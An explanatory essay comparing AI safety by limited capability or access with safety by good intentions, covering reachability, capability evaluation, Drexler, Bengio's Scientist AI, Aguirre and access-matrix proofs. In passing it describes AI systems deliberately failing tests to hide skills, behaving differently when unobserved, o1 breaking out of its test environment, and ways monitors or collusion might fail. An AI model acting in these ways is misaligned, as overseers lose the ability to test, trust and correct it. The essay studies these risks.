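# Judging AI Safety by What a System Can Do: Capability Bounds, Reachability and Their Limits

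## What it means to judge safety by ability

Most arguments that an AI system is safe are based on how it behaves. For example, its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests, and it refused them in tests. Another approach is to try to show that the system could not cause the harm even if it or its user tried. Operating systems have protected files this way for decades by giving each program limited rights. The approach matters more now that large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, also run software and act on other computers for their users.

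Suppose a company gives an AI assistant access to its customer database. It could let the assistant log in as an administrator and rely on the developer's training, which has taught the assistant never to delete the database. Or it could give the assistant an account that can only read tables and add rows, so that the database server rejects every deletion command. The two arrangements usually look the same. But if a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to delete everything, or if the training has a gap, the assistant with the administrator login may delete the database, while the one with the limited account would only get an error if it tried.

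To state the difference exactly, let Π be the set of all behaviours open to the assistant, where a behaviour is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and let π* be the one it has adopted. Let R(π) be the set of outcomes that could occur if the assistant followed π. Let F, the *forbidden set*, be the set of outcomes that must never happen. Here, its only member is the loss of the database.

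- Safety by intention: R(π*) ∩ F = ∅
- Safety by ability: for every π in Π, R(π) ∩ F = ∅

An assistant is safe by intention if the behaviour it has adopted, π*, cannot lead to a forbidden outcome, and safe by ability if no behaviour in Π, the set of behaviours it might have adopted, can do so. The *reachable set* contains every outcome that some behaviour in Π can lead to, so safety by ability means that the reachable set contains no forbidden outcome. Safety by ability implies safety by intention because π* is in Π. The reverse does not hold. The assistant with the administrator's login is safe by intention because it never deletes the database, but it is not safe by ability because it could.

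Some analyses compute the reachable set by starting from what the system has and applying rules of the form "whoever has these can get that" until nothing new appears. The result is the *closure*, which *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) defines as the smallest set that contains the starting items and that no rule can enlarge.

Because the claim is about every behaviour in Π, nobody needs to know which behaviour, π*, the system has adopted. This helps because testers only ever see π* in the situations they thought to try. The claim also covers both misuse, where a user steers the system towards a harmful behaviour, and misalignment, where training has left the system with aims that lead it to one, because in either case the harmful behaviour has to come from Π.

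The analyst doesn't need to know the system's motives but does need to know its options. Π must include whatever the user can add, such as other tools, a borrowed password, further training of the model, or the user's own labour, because a single overlooked option can make the claim false.

Limiting the assistant's account also makes the assistant less useful. It cannot delete the database, but it also cannot remove a duplicate row or erase a customer's record when the customer asks, because the server can check whether the account may delete but not whether a particular deletion is a good idea. If 999 deletions out of a thousand would have been proper, the restriction blocks all thousand to stop one. Safety by intention, where it can be achieved, avoids this loss, since a well-trained assistant would carry out the 999 and decline the other.

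### Skill and access

"Capability" has two easily confused meanings in this subject. AI researchers mostly use it to mean a skill, such as writing working database commands. In computer security, it means a right of access, often in the form of a token that a program presents to use a file or service.

Harm often requires both skill and access. A model that writes flawless database commands cannot damage a company's records if it runs in a chat window with no connection to any database and its user has no login. Similarly, a careless administrator might leave a small model that sorts support tickets running under an account with full rights over the database. The records are safe as long as the model cannot write a valid command, but they would be at risk if someone replaced it with a more capable model without changing the account.

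From here on, *capability* means something a system would succeed at often enough to matter if it or its user tried. A *permission* is a right the system holds directly, such as the right to read a file or call a tool.

A system may be able to bring about more than its own permissions allow, because other programs can act for it. Suppose the assistant with the limited account can also file maintenance requests, and a nightly script with full rights carries out every request it finds. The assistant has no permission to delete the database, but it can file a request that makes the script delete it. The deletion is therefore part of the assistant's *authority*, meaning everything it can bring about through its own permissions and through other programs that act for it. The limited account in the opening example makes the assistant safe by ability only if no such script exists, and much of access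 control theory is about how to determine whether one does.

*Propensity* is how likely a system is to do something that it is able to do. Training an assistant to leave the database alone lowers its propensity to delete data, whereas removing the account's permission to delete data, and any route around that restriction, shrinks the reachable set.

### Capability control and motivation selection

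The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about how people could keep control of a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Capability control limits what the machine can do, while motivation selection shapes its goals, for instance by writing human values into it directly. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists the main methods of capability control. Boxing limits contact between the machine and the outside world. Stunting limits its faculties or its access to information. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest, and tripwires shut it down if a test shows it has crossed a boundary.

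Not all of these methods give safety by ability. Boxing limits the machine's access and stunting limits its skill, so both make Π smaller. An incentive leaves Π unchanged and affects which behaviour the machine is likely to choose, so it belongs with safety by intention, even though Bostrom lists it under capability control. A tripwire is somewhere in between, since it lets the machine begin a forbidden course of action but is meant to stop it from finishing. A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *option control*, contrasts control over an AI's motivations with control over its options. "Options" is a better word for what Π contains, but the essay also includes incentives under control over options, in the form of making the AI's best alternative to a takeover more attractive.

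Bostrom thought of capability control as a supplement to motivation selection, useful mainly until the harder work on motives is finished. *Superintelligence 20*, the same reading group's guide to a later chapter, describes it as short-term. His reasons depend on how powerful the machine is. A boxed machine needs some contact with the world to be useful, and small channels are hard to close. It may be difficult to limit a machine's abilities enough to make it safe without making it useless, and a very intelligent machine could infer a lot from little information. These are good reasons to doubt a box around a superintelligence, but they apply much less to a database server that rejects commands from a program that sorts tickets. We need evidence to judge where a present-day AI agent falls between those two cases.

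### What it takes for a model to be able to do something

Unlike access rights, a system's skills are not written down, and it is surprisingly hard to say what a claim like "this model can write malware" means.

Asking a model to do a task can miss a skill it has. The model may fail because the request was badly worded, because it had no room to work through the problem in steps, or because its developer trained it to refuse. Evaluators therefore work on *elicitation*, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the model's best performance. This suggests defining ability so that a model can do X if it reliably does X under at least some conditions.

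Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that this counts too many things as capabilities. A model told to answer 57 to every question will be right when asked for 23 plus 34, but that doesn't show whether it can add. A model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark gets them right reliably, but for an equally irrelevant reason. They propose a conditional analysis instead, on which a model can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". More fully, there must be some set of background conditions (such as the prompt format and the way of sampling outputs) under which, across many queries, the model succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing X.

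The definition has caught on to some extent; *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites it in describing what such evaluations measure. But it relies on the idea of trying, which is hard to apply to a language model. A person who tries to add two numbers has an intention and can usually tell us about it, but there is no agreed fact about what a language model intends, and we have only its input and output text to go on.

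Harding and Sharadin avoid this problem with a behavioural test. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when something relevant to X changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant does. A model that is adding should change its answer when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when "what is 23 plus 34" is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34". The model that follows the instruction to say 57 fails because its answer doesn't change when the numbers do. An evaluator then discards every output that was not an attempt and scores the rest. This excludes refusals, as a safety analysis requires, because a model that declines 95 requests in a hundred and answers the other five correctly should not be counted as unable to do the task.

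The test's inventors acknowledge that it does not always work. In translation, nearly any change to the wording is a relevant change, so there is nothing to hold constant. It is also unclear how much an evaluator has to reword a question before memorized answers stop helping.

A worse case for safety purposes is a model that always returns the correct sum plus one. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it counts as trying to add. Because it is wrong every time, it is judged unable to add, even though it must be computing the sum to be off by exactly one. Harding and Sharadin allow that behaviour may not settle such questions and that researchers may have to look inside the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a notion of capability based on a model's internals, under which a model can add if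 it contains any circuit that performs addition, even if that circuit is never active. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model is trying, but applying it requires finding the circuit.

On the conditional analysis, ordinary refusal training leaves most of a model's capabilities intact but makes the model less likely to try to use them, which fits the distinction between capability and propensity. But if training were so thorough that no prompt could get the model to attempt X, it would seem natural to say that the training had removed the ability, even though it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin can address this by requiring that some suitable action be "practically available" to the model, which they suggest measuring by how probable the model is to take that action. However, this makes capability depend partly on propensity. In this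 extreme case, it seems hard to distinguish a language model that would never attempt X under any prompt from one that cannot do X.

"Reliably" needs a threshold, because a program that picks every word at random has some chance of producing any text, including a working computer virus, and nobody would call that a capability. A safety analysis needs a different threshold from a product brochure. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a very low success rate below which a task counts as statistically impossible for a model, and a higher one above which the model can reliably solve it. Many tasks fall in between. A model that succeeds at a task once in a hundred attempts is not reliable at it, but a user who can run 500 independent attempts and recognise a success has a more than 99 per cent chance of getting at least one.

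Averages can also understate what a model can do. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance over a range of queries and prompts is well above a baseline. Suppose a model succeeds every time with one prompt template out of a thousand and never with the others. Its average is 0.1 per cent, so this measure counts the capability as absent, even though anyone who knows the right template can use it whenever they like.

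It also matters what "the model" refers to. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that catches every harmful output before the user sees it. The deployed system then lacks the harmful ability, but the model inside it still has it, just as you can still break vases in general when someone has wrapped one of them in padding. A claim of safety by ability can be true of the filtered system, but it stops applying if someone gets the model without the filter. That takes no special effort for a model with *open weights*, whose parameters anyone can download.

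On the conditional analysis, a model is able to do X if there is *some* set of conditions under which it would succeed when it tried. Saying that it is unable to do X therefore means claiming that it would fail under *every* set of conditions. One successful prompt can prove that a model has an ability, but any number of failures leaves open the possibility that another prompt would have worked. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a survey of large general-purpose models, pointed out in 2021 that nobody can list all the prompts, so it is hard to say definitely that any task is beyond a model's reach. An *inability argument*, which rests the case for safety on evidence that a model lacks the skill to do harm, has to account for the possibility that an untested prompt would reveal that skill.

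## Arguments for and against relying on limited ability

Because no number of failed attempts can prove that a model lacks a skill, limited ability may look like a weak foundation for safety. The usual answer is that a system's motives are a weaker one. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system causes serious harm only if it has the skill to do so, has the access it needs, and makes the attempt, either on its own account or because a user directs it to.
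2. People outside the system can test its skills and enforce limits on its access.
3. Nobody can yet read a system's motives reliably enough to know what it will attempt.
4. So developers should make systems safe by limiting skill or access, and not by trusting that no attempt will come.

Under the first premise, harm requires skill, access and an attempt, so removing any one of them prevents it. Good motives would be an equally effective safeguard if anyone could verify them, which is why the argument needs the third premise.

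### Testing the premises

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives some support to the first premise. It describes misuse as a chain in which a person acquires the necessary capabilities and carries out the misuse, the misuse harms people, and society responds. Many of the necessary capabilities have nothing to do with AI. Someone with the formula for a new toxin still needs the ingredients and a way to make it, and someone with ten thousand AI-written political posts still needs social media accounts that look authentic. A restriction can therefore prevent misuse by withholding just one thing that the person can't do without.

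The argument from limited ability is harder to apply to accidents. An assistant that misreads an instruction about duplicates and empties the customer table has not attempted any harm. The premise still holds if "attempt" covers any action that leads to the harm, whatever its aim. But the assistant emptied the table because it had too little skill, so limiting its skill further would make such accidents more likely. The essayist Gwern makes a similar point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* about systems that only learn from a fixed set of data. Such systems may be safe in that they take no actions, but unsafe because they fail badly as soon as circumstances stop being routine. Limiting access, by contrast, helps with both accidents and deliberate harm.

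Some harms don't come from any particular action. Gwern notes that navigation apps give each driver a sensible route, but the combined effect may be worse traffic for everyone. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a gradual loss of control as people hand over more decisions to AI. In such a case, a server has no forbidden command to reject. The first premise is therefore about harms that can be traced to a specific action, such as a break-in or a deletion.

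The second premise is more secure for access than for skill, because a program does not gain permissions by becoming more skilled. But an enforced limit works only while the enforcer controls the place where it applies. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, could switch off its safety filter by removing a few lines of code. Keeping the weights private helps until they leak, as those of Meta's Llama language model did a week after the company began giving them to researchers on request.

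In support of the third premise, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour during training and testing but the wrong behaviour after release. Suppose one assistant has learned to protect customer records and another has learned to avoid whatever its testers penalise. Both leave the records alone in every test and behave differently only when nobody is testing. Good behaviour in tests is therefore not enough to show that a system has learned the intended goal, though researchers could still learn to read goals from a model's internals.

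The premise is weaker when applied to a human user's motives, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are and watch what they do over time. For example, an account that produces hundreds of persuasive emails to bank customers should be investigated, even though one such email proves very little about the user's motives.

The second and third premises are also in some tension. A system with reason to hide a skill could fail a test on purpose, and whether it was trying is a question about its motives. An argument from inability therefore still has some of the uncertainty it was supposed to avoid. Enforced limits on access don't have this problem, so the argument is strongest when it relies on them.

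Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion also assumes that the drawbacks of limiting the assistant are acceptable. Switching it off would remove all its skill and access, but no company would call that a solution. Most of the objections are about what a limit's drawbacks are, who bears them, and how long the protection lasts.

### Dual use

Attackers who want to break into a program and owners who want to repair it need the same skill in finding flaws, so a model that cannot search code for flaws is useless to both. Anderljung and Hazell observe that defenders might win in the long run. If it is possible to write code without vulnerabilities, a defender who keeps finding and fixing them will eventually have none left to fix. Taking the skill away from everyone would delay this outcome.

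They call the general problem the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*, since nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones, and they propose to estimate it by multiplying two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a misuse that is caught ÷ average effect on a use that is caught)

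The product is the harm that the restriction prevents divided by the value that it destroys, so anything above 1 counts in its favour, before the cost of running it. (One sentence in the paper states the second ratio upside down, but the formula has it this way round.)

In the earlier example, one of a thousand deletions is destructive. Suppose each harmless deletion is worth $1 and losing the database costs $100,000. The value ratio is then about 100. Blocking every deletion affects good and bad requests equally, so the targetedness ratio is 1 and the product is about 100, which justifies the block. Now suppose the company makes a backup every night and can recover from a deletion for $500. The value ratio falls to about 0.5, and the same block destroys about twice as much value as it saves.

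A more selective restriction might still be worthwhile. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI detector that recognised 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of other text. A filter that blocked bad and good deletions at those same rates would have a targetedness ratio of about 2.9, which would bring the product to about 1.4. But it would let through 74 per cent of the destructive requests. The tradeoff can therefore show that a restriction is worth having, but not that it makes the forbidden outcome unreachable.

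Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act late in the chain of events that leads to harm, by limiting the damage or punishing the person responsible, because more of the facts are known by then. A developer who sees a question about the best way into a network cannot tell whether a criminal or a security consultant is asking, while police investigating a break-in usually can. They think restricting capabilities makes more sense when later measures don't work well enough, when the potential harm is very large, or when the restriction barely affects legitimate use. Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions. Governments try to stop other countries from acquiring them because there is no good defence against them and retaliation is itself catastrophic.

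Anderljung and Hazell's example of toxin prediction is similar. MegaSyn is a program that designs molecules for new medicines and normally penalises toxicity. In 2021 two researchers set it to reward toxicity instead. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, it listed over 40,000 toxins and predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such models only through a provider's servers, so that the provider could release highly toxic results only to approved researchers. This might leave fewer people able to cause harm, but the researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a determined chemist could do the same. Anderljung and Hazell accept this and think that having chemical synthesis companies screen orders probably matters more.

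Spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a message tailored to one victim, is at the other extreme. A fraudulent message can look like an ordinary marketing email, so a model that could not write phishing emails would also be bad at writing marketing emails. Here they favour restrictions that leave the skill intact and make misuse easier to trace, such as logging suspicious requests and marking the output so that others can recognise it. These measures have little effect on honest users. They make misuse riskier but still possible, so they support safety by deterrence more than safety by limited ability.

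Dual use is a strong objection to removing a general skill, but a weaker one to withholding a specific ingredient or permission. The objection is weakest when the harmful use requires something that the beneficial use does not. For example, repairing a company's code requires finding its flaws, but does not require access to anyone else's servers.

### Cost and competition

If a limited system is less useful, its owner may lose to a competitor who doesn't accept the limit. Gwern develops this objection for *tool AIs*, which only give information, whereas *agent AIs* also act on it.

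Part of the argument is economic, because a person who has to approve each step soon becomes the bottleneck. If human approval takes up a fraction h of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the process by at most a factor of 1/h. A trading firm whose human supervisor accounts for half of the delay in each decision can at most double its speed, while competitors without supervisors have no such limit. People also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but by about 2007, according to Gwern, mistakes introduced by the humans increasingly decided the games.

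The other part of the argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line from 0 to 1 where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". If it learns from random examples, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to locate the point to within ε, or about a thousand for an accuracy of 0.001. If it can choose each example, it can halve the interval each time and needs about log₂(1/ε) examples, or about ten for the same accuracy. Gwern gives many cases in which systems learn faster by choosing their own data, and mentions AlphaGo, which learned to predict the moves of human Go players and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

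Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match or beat a tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. An agent that only communicates is a tool, so an agent can copy the tool unless acting would do better. In the notation used earlier, the tool's set of behaviours Π′ is a subset of the agent's set Π, so the best behaviour in Π is at least as good as the best in Π′.

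The same inclusion also gives an argument for limits. If Π′ is a subset of Π, the agent can reach everything the tool can, so it is at least as dangerous as the tool, as well as at least as useful. The proof establishes that a limit never improves the best possible performance, but it doesn't establish how much performance is lost.

How much a limit slows a system down depends a great deal on the kind of limit. Requiring a human to approve every trade slows a firm down enormously, while a permission check takes a negligible fraction of a second. Many of the "actions" that make systems more intelligent also have no effect outside the machine. AlphaGo played against itself with access only to a Go board, and a program can choose its next training example without an administrator's login. Gwern replies that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, and that a system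 can do more when it controls more layers. This is true, but a system's control over the outer layers can still be limited.

Competition matters less when a limit applies to everyone. Anderljung and Hazell point to commercial drones, which have built-in boundaries they will not cross. A manufacturer loses little by including the boundary if its competitors include it too. Gwern expects that regulation and fear of disaster may slow the adoption of agents, but that the pressure to adopt them will always exist. Gwern seems right about firms that keep the gains while others bear the harm, so competition is mainly an argument for common rules, which are difficult to agree on and enforce between countries.

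### Limits that expire

Even if today's model cannot design a weapon, next year's might. The developer can partly address this by testing each new version, since a released model can stay fixed while people use it. Other developers are a much harder problem, because they will eventually train models that can design weapons and may not restrict them.

Bernardi and colleagues expect more developers to reach any given level of ability because training keeps getting cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computing alone for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Another estimate they cite is that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. A rule that restricted every model above a fixed level of ability would therefore cover more and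 more developers, and someday perhaps individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Restricting only the most capable models of the day would remain manageable, but the rule would stop covering each dangerous skill once enough other developers had caught up.

They propose using the time for *adaptation*, by which they mean reducing the harm an ability does once people have it. Against phishing, a company could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise fraudulent messages (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief gets less from a successful break-in (remedy). They compare this to climate policy, where countries cut emissions and also build for a warmer world. Adaptation also leaves beneficial uses alone, which makes it attractive for dual-use abilities.

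But several of their measures actually limit access, such as keeping a person or an AI system away from the resources that a harmful act requires, and allowing only a few employees to open the most sensitive files. These measures don't expire when a new model comes out, because they apply to anyone or anything that tries to get in. A more skilled model might still find a hole in the server that its predecessor missed. Even so, expiry is mainly an argument against limits on skill, and a reason to use the time those limits provide to strengthen limits on access. How much time that is depends on how soon open models catch up.

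Restricting an AI's skills can be worthwhile even if the protection is temporary. A two-year delay helps a lot if hospitals and power companies use the time to repair their systems, but very little otherwise.

### Useful enough to be dangerous

A system with enough ability to be worth having might also have enough to do serious harm. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) describes this dilemma for systems built from many smaller parts. More powerful parts are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete.

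Limiting ability works when at least one set of abilities and permissions is enough for the job but not enough to bring about a forbidden outcome. This objection succeeds when no such set exists.

Some jobs can be done safely with limited abilities, while others require abilities that create a risk. A system that adds orders can use the limited account described earlier, which cannot delete anything. But an assistant that answers customers' emails about their accounts needs to read private records and send messages to outsiders, and anything that can do both can leak the records. The company could use two assistants, one that reads the records and passes only a yes or no to the other, but then the one that writes to the customer cannot explain much, which may be acceptable for some jobs and not for others.

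The objection is usually weak for a bookkeeping assistant, because the job is narrow and someone can list what it requires. It is far stronger for a system meant to do anything a skilled person could do at a computer, since that includes most of what a skilled criminal could do at one. People proposing general-purpose systems with built-in limits have tried to avoid this problem by limiting something other than overall ability.

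### Drexler's bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed one such design in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very advanced AI need not be a single agent with its own plans. It could consist of many services, such as translation, engineering design or theorem proving, which people combine as needed. Together, the services might be able to do anything, including develop new services, but each would have a bounded task and bounded resources and time to complete it.

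Both training and access to information limit what each service can do. Drexler reasoned that if developers optimise a system for one task and penalise it for the computing it uses, training will remove abilities that the task doesn't need. He expected, for example, that an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle. A service also cannot use or pass on information it never received, however it works internally, and no amount of reasoning from pure physics would yield a Wikipedia article. Drexler did not want to limit general knowledge as such, because he thought it could improve a service such as translation without making it dangerous.

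The prediction about skills has held up poorly. Large language models translate, plan routes and write programs with the same parameters, because training one general model and adapting it turned out to be cheaper than training a separate model for each task. The limit on information is sounder in principle, but it excludes little when the training data includes much of the internet.

Ngo also objects that many tasks don't divide neatly into parts. Writing an essay about somebody's ideas requires an overall impression of them that changes during the writing, and it is hard to see how one service could hold that impression while another did the writing. The services also need a coordinator to choose and combine them. To do this for any task over long periods, the coordinator would need broad knowledge and great skill at planning, and if it had a goal of its own, it could use all the services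 to pursue it. Firms would also have reason to remove the people who work between the services. Ngo sees little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on the services' advice or work, and the combined system may end up with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value.

Drexler's report answered the last point by arguing that carrying out a plan quickly is different from choosing it, so even fierce competition need not push leaders to hand over strategic decisions. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* replies to the rest by comparing AI to a large organisation. Several models propose competing plans, others criticise them, people choose, and specialised systems carry out the parts with a defined authority and budget. Collusion would be difficult because the critics and monitors have opposing roles, different training and limited means of communication.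 Drexler concludes that the dilemma between limiting capability and relying on alignment "dissolves", because safety comes from the structure and no single component has to be trustworthy.

This is a different kind of limit from the 2019 one. The later version lets the models have any level of skill but limits what each can do with it, so it avoids the problem with general language models. It also depends on people keeping to the structure when a single agent with full access would be quicker. The essay treats the growth of multi-component systems as a sign that AI is moving in the right direction, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services. The issue's title, "My agents are working. Are yours?", suggests that Gwern was right about the demand for agents too. The two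 predictions are compatible, because a service can be an agent, but only Drexler's limits on authority and budget would make such a service safe by ability.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want to limit agency instead. They list several ways to make an agent less dangerous, including narrower knowledge, a smaller range of actions and a shorter planning horizon, and then propose a system, *Scientist AI*, that could know as much as any other but would have no goals to pursue. Its world model produces theories that might explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

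Three design choices are meant to keep a predictive AI system from influencing the world or pursuing hidden aims. First, its training objective would be fixed in advance and independent of its effects on the real world, so the system could not score better by changing the world to fit its predictions. Second, the objective would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, so more computing power should bring the system closer to that solution and leave less room for hidden aims. Third, users could ask about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence, because a forecast of an election, for example, might otherwise affect the result and so come true.

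The Scientist AI could help human scientists, help researchers build more advanced AI safely, and serve as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm and block it if that probability exceeded a set tolerance. For example, if an agent proposed a command with an estimated 3 per cent chance of destroying a company's database and the company accepted no more than 0.1 per cent, the command would not run. This guardrail limits the agent's access, but it is only as reliable as the estimates.

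But a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI, who explains that a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then reports the result to the user, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers could leave out the last step, but a user could just as easily put it back. Someone with a Scientist AI could ask for the probability of success after each of a thousand possible actions, have a short program execute the most promising one, and repeat. The predictor would still have no goals, but the whole system would pursue the user's. Bengio and colleagues limit only the predictor, so the claim of safety does not automatically extend to what people build around it.

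The short essay *Tools want to become agents* raises a related difficulty. If someone asks a tool for the most effective plan, and the tool is the most capable resource available, the best plan may be to let the tool act. Asking for a plan for an imagined world without the system seems to avoid this, since the plan cannot rely on the system's help, but the plan could still be to build a different agent.

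Bengio and colleagues propose the guardrail in case people build agents anyway, and it protects those who choose to use it. On competition, they argue that science can move fast without agents because predictions are enough to design good experiments. That would capture some of the benefit that Gwern attributes to choosing one's own data, but people would still have to run the experiments, and the limit of 1/h on the speed of the whole process would apply. In 2025 the proposal was still a research plan, so there was no working system to compare with an agent.

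### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He argues that nobody should build systems with all three until there is a guarantee that they are secure. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is intelligent but narrow, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions may be general and intelligent without being autonomous. All of these would remain legal, and Aguirre expects them to provide most of what people want from AI. To enforce this restriction, he proposes hard limits on computing power, stricter liability for developers, and safety standards.

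This has an advantage over a general limit on ability, because it gives up only the systems in the overlap. But a system with two of the properties needs only one more to enter the forbidden region, and autonomy may be the easiest to add. The short program that turns a Scientist AI into an agent would do the same for a chatbot. Autonomy may also develop without anyone intending it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model breaking out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. If that is right, developers cannot raise intelligence indefinitely without also increasing autonomy.

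The limit on computing power measures none of the three properties directly. The fall in training costs that Bernardi and colleagues describe is partly due to better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same amount of computation. A fixed limit would therefore permit more capable systems every year unless governments kept lowering it, and each reduction would affect smaller developers.

Aguirre answers the objection from competition by arguing that nobody can win the race to build such systems, because no organisation can control something it can neither predict nor understand. A later essay, "Control Inversion", announced on the *Keep the Future Human* website, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to the people who built them. On this view, a developer who accepts the limit loses nothing worth having. That gives a government or company a selfish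 reason to accept it, provided it agrees with Aguirre about who would end up in control. One that expects to keep control of its own system still has a strong reason to build it.

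## Proofs about access rights

The assistant with the limited account cannot delete the database today, but another program might later give it the right to do so. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied this problem in an exact form, trying to determine whether a particular program can ever obtain a particular right, given who holds which permissions now and the rules for passing them on.

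The security meaning of "capability" is slightly older. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966, in their design for a hypothetical operating system that would run many programs at once. Their capability, here called a *capability token*, both names an object, such as a file, and permits its use. *A Practical Formal Model for Safety Analysis in Capability-Based Systems*, by Spiessens and Van Roy, describes the idea as combining an unforgeable reference to an object with the authority to use it. Because a token can't be forged, a program that holds one needs no further check, whereas a system that relies on file names has to check separately whether the person who typed a name may open that file.

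### The access matrix

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a table called an *access matrix*. The table has a row for each subject (a program that can act) and a column for each object (a file or another program), and each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. A row therefore corresponds to the tokens one program holds, and a column to the list of programs that may use one file.

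The rules for changing the matrix are *commands*. A command first checks that certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed series of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. A command cannot loop or check that a right is absent.

In one of their examples, two programs called Sam and Joe start with no rights and no files. One command lets a program create a file and become its owner, and others let the owner give any program the right to read, write or execute it. Sam creates two files, then lets Joe execute one and read the other:

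| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

A command *leaks* a right r if it enters r into a cell that did not contain it. Let Q₀ be the starting matrix, and write Q₀ ⊢* Q if some sequence of commands leads from Q₀ to Q. Then:

- Q₀ is unsafe for r if there is a matrix Q with Q₀ ⊢* Q from which some command leaks r.
- Otherwise, Q₀ is safe for r.

Safety here again depends on what the system can do, but the analysis covers sequences of commands instead of behaviours. A leak counts even if the same command deletes the right a moment later, because a program that can read a file for an instant can copy it.

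Taken literally, the definition makes almost every useful system unsafe, because it counts even rights given on purpose, such as Sam letting Joe read Data. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether the system is safe, and show how to check safety for a single file. With Sam removed, nobody owns Data, so no command can give anyone else the right to read it.

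### Why no algorithm works for every set of rules

We can answer the question for Sam and Joe with a few lines of reasoning, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer it for every possible set of commands.

Their proof uses Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite list of instructions such as "in state q, if the cell contains X, write Y, move left and switch to state p". Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any such machine:

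1. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. If a cell contains the symbol X, its subject has a right called X over itself.
3. If the machine is in state q, the subject for the cell under the head also has a right called q over itself.
4. Each instruction becomes a command. For the instruction above, the command looks for a subject s that owns a subject s′, where s′ has the rights q and X over itself. It deletes those two rights, gives s′ the right Y over itself, and gives s the right p over itself.
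5. When the head moves beyond the part of the tape used so far, the command creates another subject.

At most one command applies at any time, so the matrix goes through the same steps as the machine. The right named after the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. If an algorithm could always determine whether a right can leak, it could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

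By applying the same construction to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, Harrison and colleagues proved the stronger result that, for one fixed set of commands, no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting matrix. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a lecture that draws on a 1978 paper by Harrison and Ruzzo, lists the problem as undecidable even when commands cannot delete or destroy anything.

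The imitation needs an unlimited supply of new subjects, but real computers have limited memory. If no command can create anything, an algorithm can always find the answer. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, so the time required can probably grow exponentially with the size of the matrix.

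One can still prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to checking whether the grammar of a programming language is ambiguous. No algorithm can do that for every grammar, but people still design grammars and prove them unambiguous. A designer who wants a proof about access rights should likewise choose rules simple enough to allow one.

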